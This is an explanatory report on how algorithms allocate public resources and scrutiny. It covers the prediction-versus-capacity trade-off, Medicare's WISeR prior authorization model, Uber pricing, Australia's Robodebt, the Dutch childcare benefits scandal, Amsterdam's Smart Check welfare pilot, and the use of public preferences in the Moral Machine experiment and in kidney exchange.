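Improving the forecasts finds 22 more people, and adding capacity finds 51 more. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the second gain divided by the first the *prediction-access ratio*. Here it is about 2.3, so adding capacity is the better use of money unless it costs more than about 2.3 times as much as improving the forecasts.

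They proved that small increases in capacity generally do more good than equal increases in *R*² under the conditions in which most programmes operate. Prediction helps most when an agency chooses people almost at random, because even a crude forecast is then a large improvement, or when its system is nearly perfect and may need better forecasts to find the last few people.

Records on 274,515 German jobseekers gave similar results, although the data did not fit the model's assumptions. Forecasts of how long people would stay unemployed had an *R*² of only 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of those who stayed unemployed for over a year, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, an agency would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers. A decision tree that fits on one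 sheet of paper did only 1% to 8% worse than the complex model, and caseworkers could explain it to the people it ranked.

The measure counts no harm from a wasted screening, which is reasonable for a meeting with a caseworker but not for a fraud investigation. It also assumes that money can buy more capacity. NHSBT cannot buy more livers, so it has more reason to improve its predictions.

The best split of a budget between surveys and payments can also depend on how an agency values its results. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulates a programme in Ethiopia that pays $100 a year to households that a short survey identifies as poor. Each survey costs $13. If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, the programme should expand its surveys and payments together. If the goal gives more weight to poorer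 households, so that a dollar counts eight times as much for a household with half the income, the programme should spend much of its early budget on surveys. Because the choice of goal changes the budget, there is good reason to settle the goal in public before commissioning a model.

### Choosing people or choosing places

An agency can also skip individual predictions and help whole schools or neighbourhoods. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, found that this often works better than targeting individuals, even when the predictions are perfect, because predictions cost money that could have paid for help.

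Suppose a district can afford to tutor 10% of its pupils. On average, 40% of the pupils in a school are already doing too well to get the full benefit. The district could tutor everyone in its weakest schools, or spend a fifth of its budget on a perfect forecast for each child. In the simplest version of Shirali and colleagues' model, each choice achieves this share of the greatest benefit the budget could buy:

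tutoring whole schools: at least 1 − *ρ* + *gρ*(1 − *b*)

choosing individual pupils: at most 1 − *p*

Here *ρ* is the average share of pupils who are already doing well (0.4), *b* is the budget as a share of the cost of tutoring everyone (0.1), and *p* is the share of the budget spent on prediction (0.2). The inequality between schools, *g*, runs from 0 to 1.

| District | Pupils already doing well, by school | Whole schools | Individual pupils |
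|---|---|---|---|
| Similar schools (*g* = 0.2) | 32% to 48% | At least 67% | At most 80% |
| Unequal schools (*g* = 0.8) | 8% to 72% | At least 89% | At most 80% |

In the unequal district, nearly every child in the weakest schools needs help, so the district wastes little by tutoring them all. The case for tutoring whole schools is stronger when the budget is small, because the district can then limit tutoring to its very weakest schools.

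Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, found the opposite for eviction prevention in St. Louis, one of the most segregated American cities, where outreach workers go door to door to tell tenants about help. Visiting every listed property in three neighbourhoods of St. Louis County would prevent an expected 12 evictions, while spending the same budget on individually chosen buildings would prevent 67. These estimates are based on court records and an assumption that a visit cuts the risk of eviction by 30%, not on observed outcomes for tenants.

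Eviction is rare, and the risky buildings were scattered even in a segregated city. In the county, about 25% of the buildings that the model flagged had an eviction within three months, compared with 0.5% of the rest. Mashiat and colleagues also counted travel costs but left out the cost of building the model, and that omission favours individual targeting. The two papers are compatible, because helping a whole area makes sense when most people in it need help, which may not be true even of a poor area.

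Even when an agency does need predictions, it may need less data than it expects. In *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Hardt and Casacuberta, 2026), an agency must choose which groups would benefit most from a programme. Estimating every group's benefit to within an error *ε* requires data proportional to 1/*ε*². Choosing groups so that the total benefit is within a fraction *ε* of the best possible requires data proportional only to 1/*ε*, provided the benefits do not cluster around the cut-off. For an error of 10%, that is roughly a tenth of the data. The agency needs less data because a group far above the cut-off will get help even if the agency badly misjudges how much it would gain. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows that when inequality is high, an agency may do more good by acting early on worse forecasts than by waiting to collect more data.

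### AI in Medicare's coverage decisions

In January 2026 the United States began using AI to help decide which treatments traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, should pay for. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history. Under prior authorization, Medicare pays for a treatment only if the doctor gets approval beforehand.

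WISeR covers a short list of services that the Medicare agency considers prone to fraud or waste. These services go through either prior authorization or a medical review before Medicare pays, according to DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026). The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that technology companies run the reviews using AI and human clinicians, and earn a share of the savings.

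That payment rule gives the companies their own objective function. A company that wrongly approves a $5,000 procedure loses its share of a possible saving, while the patient bears most of the harm if it wrongly refuses one. The companies' performance targets could correct this imbalance if they penalise wrongful refusals heavily enough. In *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025), the American College of Physicians warned of unintended consequences and called for reforms based on transparency and medical evidence.

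WISeR's first year has not ended, so nobody can evaluate it in full yet. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF, a health policy research group, used Medicare claims from 2019 to 2025 to estimate the model's possible effects. KFF expected a modest effect in the first year because few patients use the listed services. Most of the spending on those services is for skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds, and that spending has grown largely because prices rose. Prior authorization can reduce how often doctors use a product but has no direct effect on its price.

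To find out whether WISeR works, evaluators would have to examine a sample of refused patients and establish how many needed the treatment, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared risk scores with actual illness. A fall in spending would not show that it works, because refusing necessary care also saves money.

### Dispatching drivers and setting their pay

Rahwan's examples of wide-reaching algorithms included ones that allocate labour. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber do this every few seconds. A platform can collect several requests and match them together instead of always sending the nearest driver. Suppose Dina is two minutes from passenger A and four from passenger B, while Evan is three minutes from A and nine from B. If the platform sends A the nearest driver, Dina, then Evan goes to B and the passengers wait 11 minutes in total. Sending Evan to A and Dina to B cuts the total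 to seven.

The improvement is real, but it is measured only in passengers' time. B's trip may be short and badly paid, and Dina may already have waited half an hour for work. A platform could include drivers' waiting time or earnings in the calculation, as a self-driving car's planner can include risks to cyclists, but it would have to decide how much weight to give these factors.

Pay involves a similar choice. Under a simple tariff, the passenger pays for time and distance, and the company keeps a fixed share. With a 25% commission, the driver gets £15 of a £20 fare. Dynamic pricing lets the company set the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It might charge the passenger £24, offer the driver £14 and keep about 42%. Neither the passenger nor the driver could see from their own side how the split had changed.

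Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with drivers and trade union organisers to study what happened when Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK. They analysed 1.5 million trips that 258 drivers made before and after the change. Drivers' pay fell and Uber's share of fares rose. Drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs, their work and pay became less predictable, and their earnings became more unequal.

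The drivers who took part may not be typical, and a comparison over time cannot separate the effects of the new pricing from those of other changes. More drivers competing for the same passengers could explain the longer waits and some of the fall in pay. This competition explains Uber's larger share less well, because the company sets both what passengers pay and what drivers receive.

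## What went wrong with welfare algorithms?

Agencies that pay benefits also use algorithms to look for people they have overpaid. These systems allocate scrutiny and debt instead of help, and most of the people they affect have little money to fight a mistake. In Australia and the Netherlands, such systems contributed to national scandals that both governments are still paying for. Amsterdam later tried to build a fair system, using bias tests and advice from welfare recipients, but abandoned it after a live trial.

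In each case, the algorithm caused only part of the harm. The rest came from laws, recovery policies and the lack of anyone who could notice and correct mistakes.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and involved no machine learning. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A computer compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records, and the scheme used a method called *income averaging* to calculate debts from the mismatches.

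Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records covered a longer period, usually a year. The department divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits with no earnings. Their annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 each fortnight.

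The table shows the debt under simplified, invented rules. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100.

| Each fortnight on benefits | Using real income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid it while on benefits would have the same tax record but would owe that money. Officials cannot tell the two people apart from the annual figure, so a mismatch justifies asking for payslips but does not prove a debt.

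Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analysed the data for the official inquiry into robodebt. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he explained that many recipients do not have steady earnings. Students were especially exposed to errors from averaging because the academic and tax years do not coincide. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

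Before Robodebt, a mismatch prompted staff to seek payroll records from employers. Robodebt largely dropped that check, which would have caught many of the errors, and left recipients to disprove the department's figure, sometimes with payslips several years old. The arithmetic would have been just as wrong if a clerk had done it by hand, but automation made it easy to repeat.

The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government took until November 2019 to announce that it would stop raising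 debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

### The inquiry and the bill

A Royal Commission into Robodebt, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard 115 witnesses, and its evidence included accounts from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

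Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, had expected to learn how a "patently unreliable methodology" became government practice. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. She also found it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal. Her 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. She referred key figures for possible civil or criminal action in a chapter that remained sealed.

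The first class action settlement paid victims about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed in September 2024, and the government agreed to pay more. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the new settlement at A$548.5 million. Information Age breaks this down into A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

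*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, an average of A$3,800 each. The class action lawyers say victims have won or been refunded more than A$2.4 billion in total, so a scheme meant to save money has cost the government more than the unlawful debts it raised.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

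Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of childcare from the government. It covers up to 96% for families on low incomes and about a third for those on high incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so even an honest family may have to return some money.

In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked, mainly from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority:

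1. Developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect.
2. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, and the total was its risk score.
3. The tax authority automatically approved applications with low scores.
4. A civil servant reviewed those with the highest scores, and the family's payments stopped in the meantime.

One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because applicants received a higher risk score for not being Dutch citizens. The model also learned from new cases, and if officials had been harsher on foreign families, it could learn to repeat their judgements.

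According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the model would select an applicant of foreign descent in 2018 were 5.74 times the odds for other applicants. For example, if the model selected 2% of other applicants, it would have selected about 10% of those of foreign descent. This odds ratio does not isolate the effect of the citizenship question, because income and other factors may also have differed between the groups.

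Removing the model would not have removed the discrimination in officials' own investigations, which could be even more skewed than the model. The corresponding ratio for CAF, a team that looked for organised fraud, was 16.10 in 2014, compared with 8.39 for the model. In one search outside the model, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with that nationality.

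### What happened after a high score

The recovery rules caused most of the financial damage. The tax authority could reclaim a family's entire childcare benefit over a missing signature, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share of the fees. Suppose a family received €12,000 towards childcare but failed to pay €200 of its own contribution. Under a proportionate rule, the family might have had to repay a small part of the benefit, but the tax authority could demand the full €12,000.

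Another rule made such a debt harder to repay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they automatically assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence, and the parent lost the right to pay in instalments. Poorer families suffered most because they had received larger benefits and so had more to repay.

The tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke down.

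This was formally a human-in-the-loop (HITL) system, because a civil servant reviewed every high-scoring application. But the reviewer could not see why the model had given a family a high score, and the rules left little room for leniency once the reviewer found a mistake. Even with a perfectly accurate model, families with a missing signature would have faced the same recovery process. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

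Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious debt. The scandal became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

### Redress

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). About a third of the recognised victims had failed an initial check and qualified only after a longer review, which gave them more opportunity to tell their own story.

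Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. According to ministers' answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), more than €1.7 billion in total had been paid by the end of 2025.

Many parents are still waiting for a final settlement. More than 20,000 had claimed for additional losses by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 such claims. It aims to settle them all by the end of 2027, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament. The government is moving claimants out of the queue for an expert committee, which would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear it.

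In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* alleged that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, rejected the claim. Part of the dispute concerns parents who lost their benefits for supposedly ignoring letters. Palmen wrote that the records can show that the tax authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent replied. Poor records had already made it hard for parents to defend themselves, and now make it hard to establish who was wronged. Palmen refused to reopen the cases because that would mean repeating every full review and would cause great anxiety.

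### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, as the childcare scandal was unfolding. Caseworkers there screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit applicants' homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did, and save €2.4 million a year. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* followed the project with unusual access to the model and its results, and their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

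The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model whose score is roughly a sum:

score = *f*₁(assets) + *f*₂(previous benefits) + … + *f*₁₅(number of addresses)

Each *f* is a curve that the model learns from data, and staff can read off how much each characteristic added to a person's score. Scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.56 led to a flag. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public register of algorithms, describes three human steps after a flag. One employee would check whether the case deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

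A flagged Amsterdammer therefore had far more protection than Dutch parents with high risk scores had been given. But the model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce caseworkers' prejudices. The city also admitted that deciding which of those cases had been "investigation-worthy" was subjective. That label was a proxy for a real problem with an application, much as spending was a proxy for need in the American hospital algorithm.

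### Four ways to measure bias

The first version of the model was biased against migrants on the measure the city had chosen. The table shows how that version treated two groups, with figures calculated from percentages in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
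| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Chance that a flag was wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but a flag against a Dutch citizen was more likely to be wrong. The city decided to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

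Only a model that never flagged anyone wrongly could have equalised all four. The percentages imply that 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants in the data needed investigation, compared with about 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch ones. If the model wrongly flagged 140 people per 1,000 in both groups, it would flag 26% of the 530 Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, but 35% of the 403 non-Dutch ones. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and here the city's officials did.

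The city corrected the model by *reweighting* its training data, which changes how much each past case counts during training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose cases had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link in the training data between errors and characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

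Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones, and afterwards the rates were nearly equal. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between the two groups in the chance that a flag was wrong grew substantially. The disadvantage also increased for full-time parents, who were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged.

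### The people it would investigate

The city presented its plan in 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's objections led the city to use fewer variables and to exclude age. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input as valuable.

The council wanted the project to end. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved the project because its members were too afraid of another scandal.

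The city went ahead anyway. Recipients could influence how the model worked but not whether the city used it, which is much less say than Rahwan's algorithmic social contract would give them. Elected city councillors had even less influence, because they learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. In internal tests, Smart Check had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In live use, it was barely better than they were at finding cases worth investigating, and it increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce. Its bias also changed direction.

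| Stage | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The algorithm probably flagged too many people because its threshold suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation. In ordinary use, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but it found the new bias harder to explain.

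Chance may explain some of the gap. Suppose the pilot wrongly flagged 200 people, from equal numbers of male and female applicants. A 22% gap would then mean about 110 women and 90 men, and a fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that the model was biased against women. But the city had promised a fair model, and de Koning admitted that the city could not "definitely" say this one did not discriminate.

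He wanted another year to improve it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. This was small compared with the compensation in the other two cases. The city also stopped the pilot after a few months, while Robodebt continued for years after the first warnings.

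### Other systems under challenge

Both simple rules and self-learning models can discriminate. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a simple set of rules that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to check. The rules contributed to indirect discrimination, in which apparently neutral criteria put some groups at a disadvantage. In 2023 journalists found that a more complex welfare model, which Rotterdam had already stopped using, was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers.

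Denmark and France have had similar disputes. Amnesty warned in 2024 that Denmark's fraud-detection algorithms risked subjecting welfare recipients to excessive monitoring and discrimination (Fortune, *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground*, 2024). France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. By June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the algorithm discriminated against disabled people and people on low incomes. If CNAF had tested its model as Amsterdam did, the court would have had better evidence to judge that claim.

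The debate in the Netherlands is now about whether governments should use data-driven fraud profiling at all. In May 2026 a commission there urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it is almost impossible to completely prevent discrimination in algorithms. She finds the question of a ban difficult but suggests it might be better to focus on preventing fraud in the first place.

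### The case for using a model

An agency with limited staff has to choose which applications to investigate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, which matches the Participation Council's estimate, and staff can investigate 100. If they choose at random, they will find about three of the fraudulent applications. If they use a model that selects applications four times as likely to be fraudulent as the average, they will find about 12.

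But 88 of the 100 people they investigate will still have committed no fraud. The improvement may be worth having if an investigation means one short phone call, but if it means months without income, as it did for many Dutch parents, even a fairly good model will do a lot of harm. An agency can often reduce that harm more by continuing payments during an investigation than by improving its predictions.

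A stronger argument for a model is that the alternative may also discriminate. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, which the city learned only because it needed something to compare Smart Check with. After stopping the pilot, it returned to using those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this too was a decision to use a biased process. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

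Caseworkers' bias is a good reason to test and correct their decisions, but it does not justify using a model that performs no better. Random checks on a small share of applications would help test both caseworkers and models, because they would reveal errors among people whom neither would normally suspect. The city would also investigate some people needlessly, so it would have to keep the checks brief and mild.

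Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would make mistakes too, but anyone it wrongly selected would receive an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

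## Can a public's values be turned into instructions for an algorithm?

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check and then overruled them. Other projects have built people's answers into the algorithm. Researchers ask many people to choose between pairs of outcomes, estimate weights that would explain each person's choices, and combine everyone's weights into one objective function. This is technically feasible, and in tests on past data one such algorithm shared out a charity's food more evenly than its staff had. But the result depends on who answers, what the questions leave out and which rule combines the answers, and participants can rarely make an operator follow the result.

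### Forty million crash decisions

The largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Rahwan and colleagues launched in June 2016. Each visitor sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

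A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve test six preferences twice each: the victims' sex, age, fitness, social status, number and species (human or pet). The site also varies at random whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group dies if the car does nothing. Random variation allows the researchers to isolate one feature at a time:

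effect of age = share of young characters spared − share of elderly characters spared

Averaged over all the other features, the effect of age was 0.49, so when a dilemma forced a choice between the young and the old, people spared the young about three times in four. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong.

People had only a slight preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and Awad and colleagues thought it too weak to matter much for policy. This is a problem for Rahwan's proposal, because he wanted the public to settle this trade-off, among others. The site also presented each death as certain, so an engineer can't learn from visitors' answers how much extra risk a cyclist should bear to spare a passenger a small risk. A car's planning software has to make that kind of decision on every trip.

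### Whose morality?

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes Latin America and France. The Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern countries had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

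The table gives scores for four countries, as reproduced in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). A score of 0 marks the weakest preference among the 117 ranked countries and 1 the strongest, so Japan's 0 does not mean its respondents were indifferent to the number of deaths.

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
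| More people over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Some of the differences follow from how countries are governed. Respondents favoured high-status characters more in countries with more unequal incomes, and were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally in countries where the rule of law is weaker. A manufacturer that adapted its cars to local answers would protect the poor least in the countries that already treat them worst.

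The respondents also selected themselves, since they happened to find the website and wanted to play. About 492,000 answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed the direction of any preference. A representative sample might therefore have given similar answers on the broad questions. But these data don't include people who never visited the site, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat them as conclusive.

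### What the questions left out

Visitors had to choose one group or the other. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in 2020 that this forced choice makes people seem to favor discrimination. When they added the option of treating both groups equally, most people chose it. A car could treat them equally by following a rule that ignores who the victims are, such as braking in its own lane. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had likewise ruled out any distinction by age or other personal features. Awad and colleagues had argued that a government taking that position should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. Bigman and Gray's result suggests the backlash might be milder.

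The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques objected in 2019 that visitors to the site judge a single crash, while a programmer sets a policy for all crashes. A visitor might choose to save a doctor rather than a homeless man in one imagined crash. As a policy, the same choice would mean that homeless people cross every road knowing that the cars are instructed to hit them first. A visitor who clicked on the doctor has not endorsed that policy, and nothing on the screen would prompt them to think about it.

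A more general objection is that facts about what people prefer do not establish what is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes this objection and adds that the Moral Machine left out race, although racial bias is widespread. If the site had asked about race and found a preference, no responsible engineer would have built it into a car. The site's designers had therefore made a moral judgement before they counted any answers.

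*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts averaging people's moral judgements with a famous contest in which a crowd's average guess of an ox's weight was nearly right. Anyone can check the ox's true weight, whereas in parts of Europe the average moral judgement about Roma people is prejudiced. *What should AI see?* (2022) similarly warns that following the majority's intuitions can lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities.

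These objections justify fixing some rights before anyone votes, as constitutions do. They are weaker arguments against using public preferences within those limits, because somebody's preferences will shape the algorithm anyway. Researchers have started using the Moral Machine to judge AI models. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) tests language models on its nine preferences, and the 2026 paper on robots adapts three of them. A model that matched the public's answers perfectly would reproduce the public's preference for the rich.

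### Letting models of voters vote

A car cannot hold a referendum in the second before a crash. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed doing most of the work in advance. They used 18.3 million Moral Machine decisions by 1.3 million people:

1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes.
2. Software learns a set of weights for each voter, one for every feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
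3. It averages the weights across all voters.
4. In a dilemma, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues intended the last step only for cases that no technical solution or legal rule had settled.

Suppose a self-driving car can save either three adults or two children. Two voters give every life a weight of 1. A third gives an adult 1 and a child 3. The first two would save the adults, by 3 to 2, and the third would save the children, by 6 to 3. If the car uses the average of the voters' weights, each child counts for 5/3, so the children score 3.33 and the adults 3. The car saves the children, although two of the three voters would have saved the adults.

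Averaging counts the strength of a preference as well as its direction. But the software infers strength from how consistently a voter answers, so someone who wavers on hard cases gets smaller weights and less influence than someone who doesn't.

Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. With two options, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases, and with ten options in 95.1%. This shows that averaging loses little, but it doesn't show whether the individual models represented people accurately. In simulations, the learning step needed about 30 comparisons per voter to reach 84% accuracy, but real visitors supplied only about 14 each. Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work that eases this shortage by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so the software can use everyone's answers to learn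 each person's model. Noothigattu and colleagues also expected much of the noise from careless or poorly informed voters to cancel out.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people with kidney failure have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors, and an algorithm searches for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often, several combinations tie for the most transplants. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used the public's preferences to break the ties.

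They first asked 100 paid online participants which characteristics of a patient a policy ought to consider. Eighty mentioned age, which the question had given as an example, 53 mentioned behaviour that affects health, and 44 mentioned general health. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in these three respects. From their 8,092 choices the researchers calculated a score *p* for each type of patient, so that

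chance that people choose patient *i* over patient *j* = *p*(*i*) / (*p*(*i*) + *p*(*j*))

| Patient | How often people chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 94.0% | 1 |
| Aged 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.24 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 56.1% | 0.07 |
| Aged 70, five drinks a day, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

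Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of a kidney exchange twenty times. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores, but when the scores were used, patients of the first type found one almost twice as often as patients of the last type. Nearly all of the change was among patients with hard-to-match blood types, since the others usually got a kidney either way.

Noothigattu and colleagues objected to treating such scores as measures of benefit. If people choose a young patient over an old one nine times in ten, that does not mean the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. In the simulations, the matches hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, so the objection mostly does not apply to tie-breaking. The sizes of the scores would matter a great deal if the algorithm could give up a transplant to help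 a preferred patient, so the researchers did not allow this.

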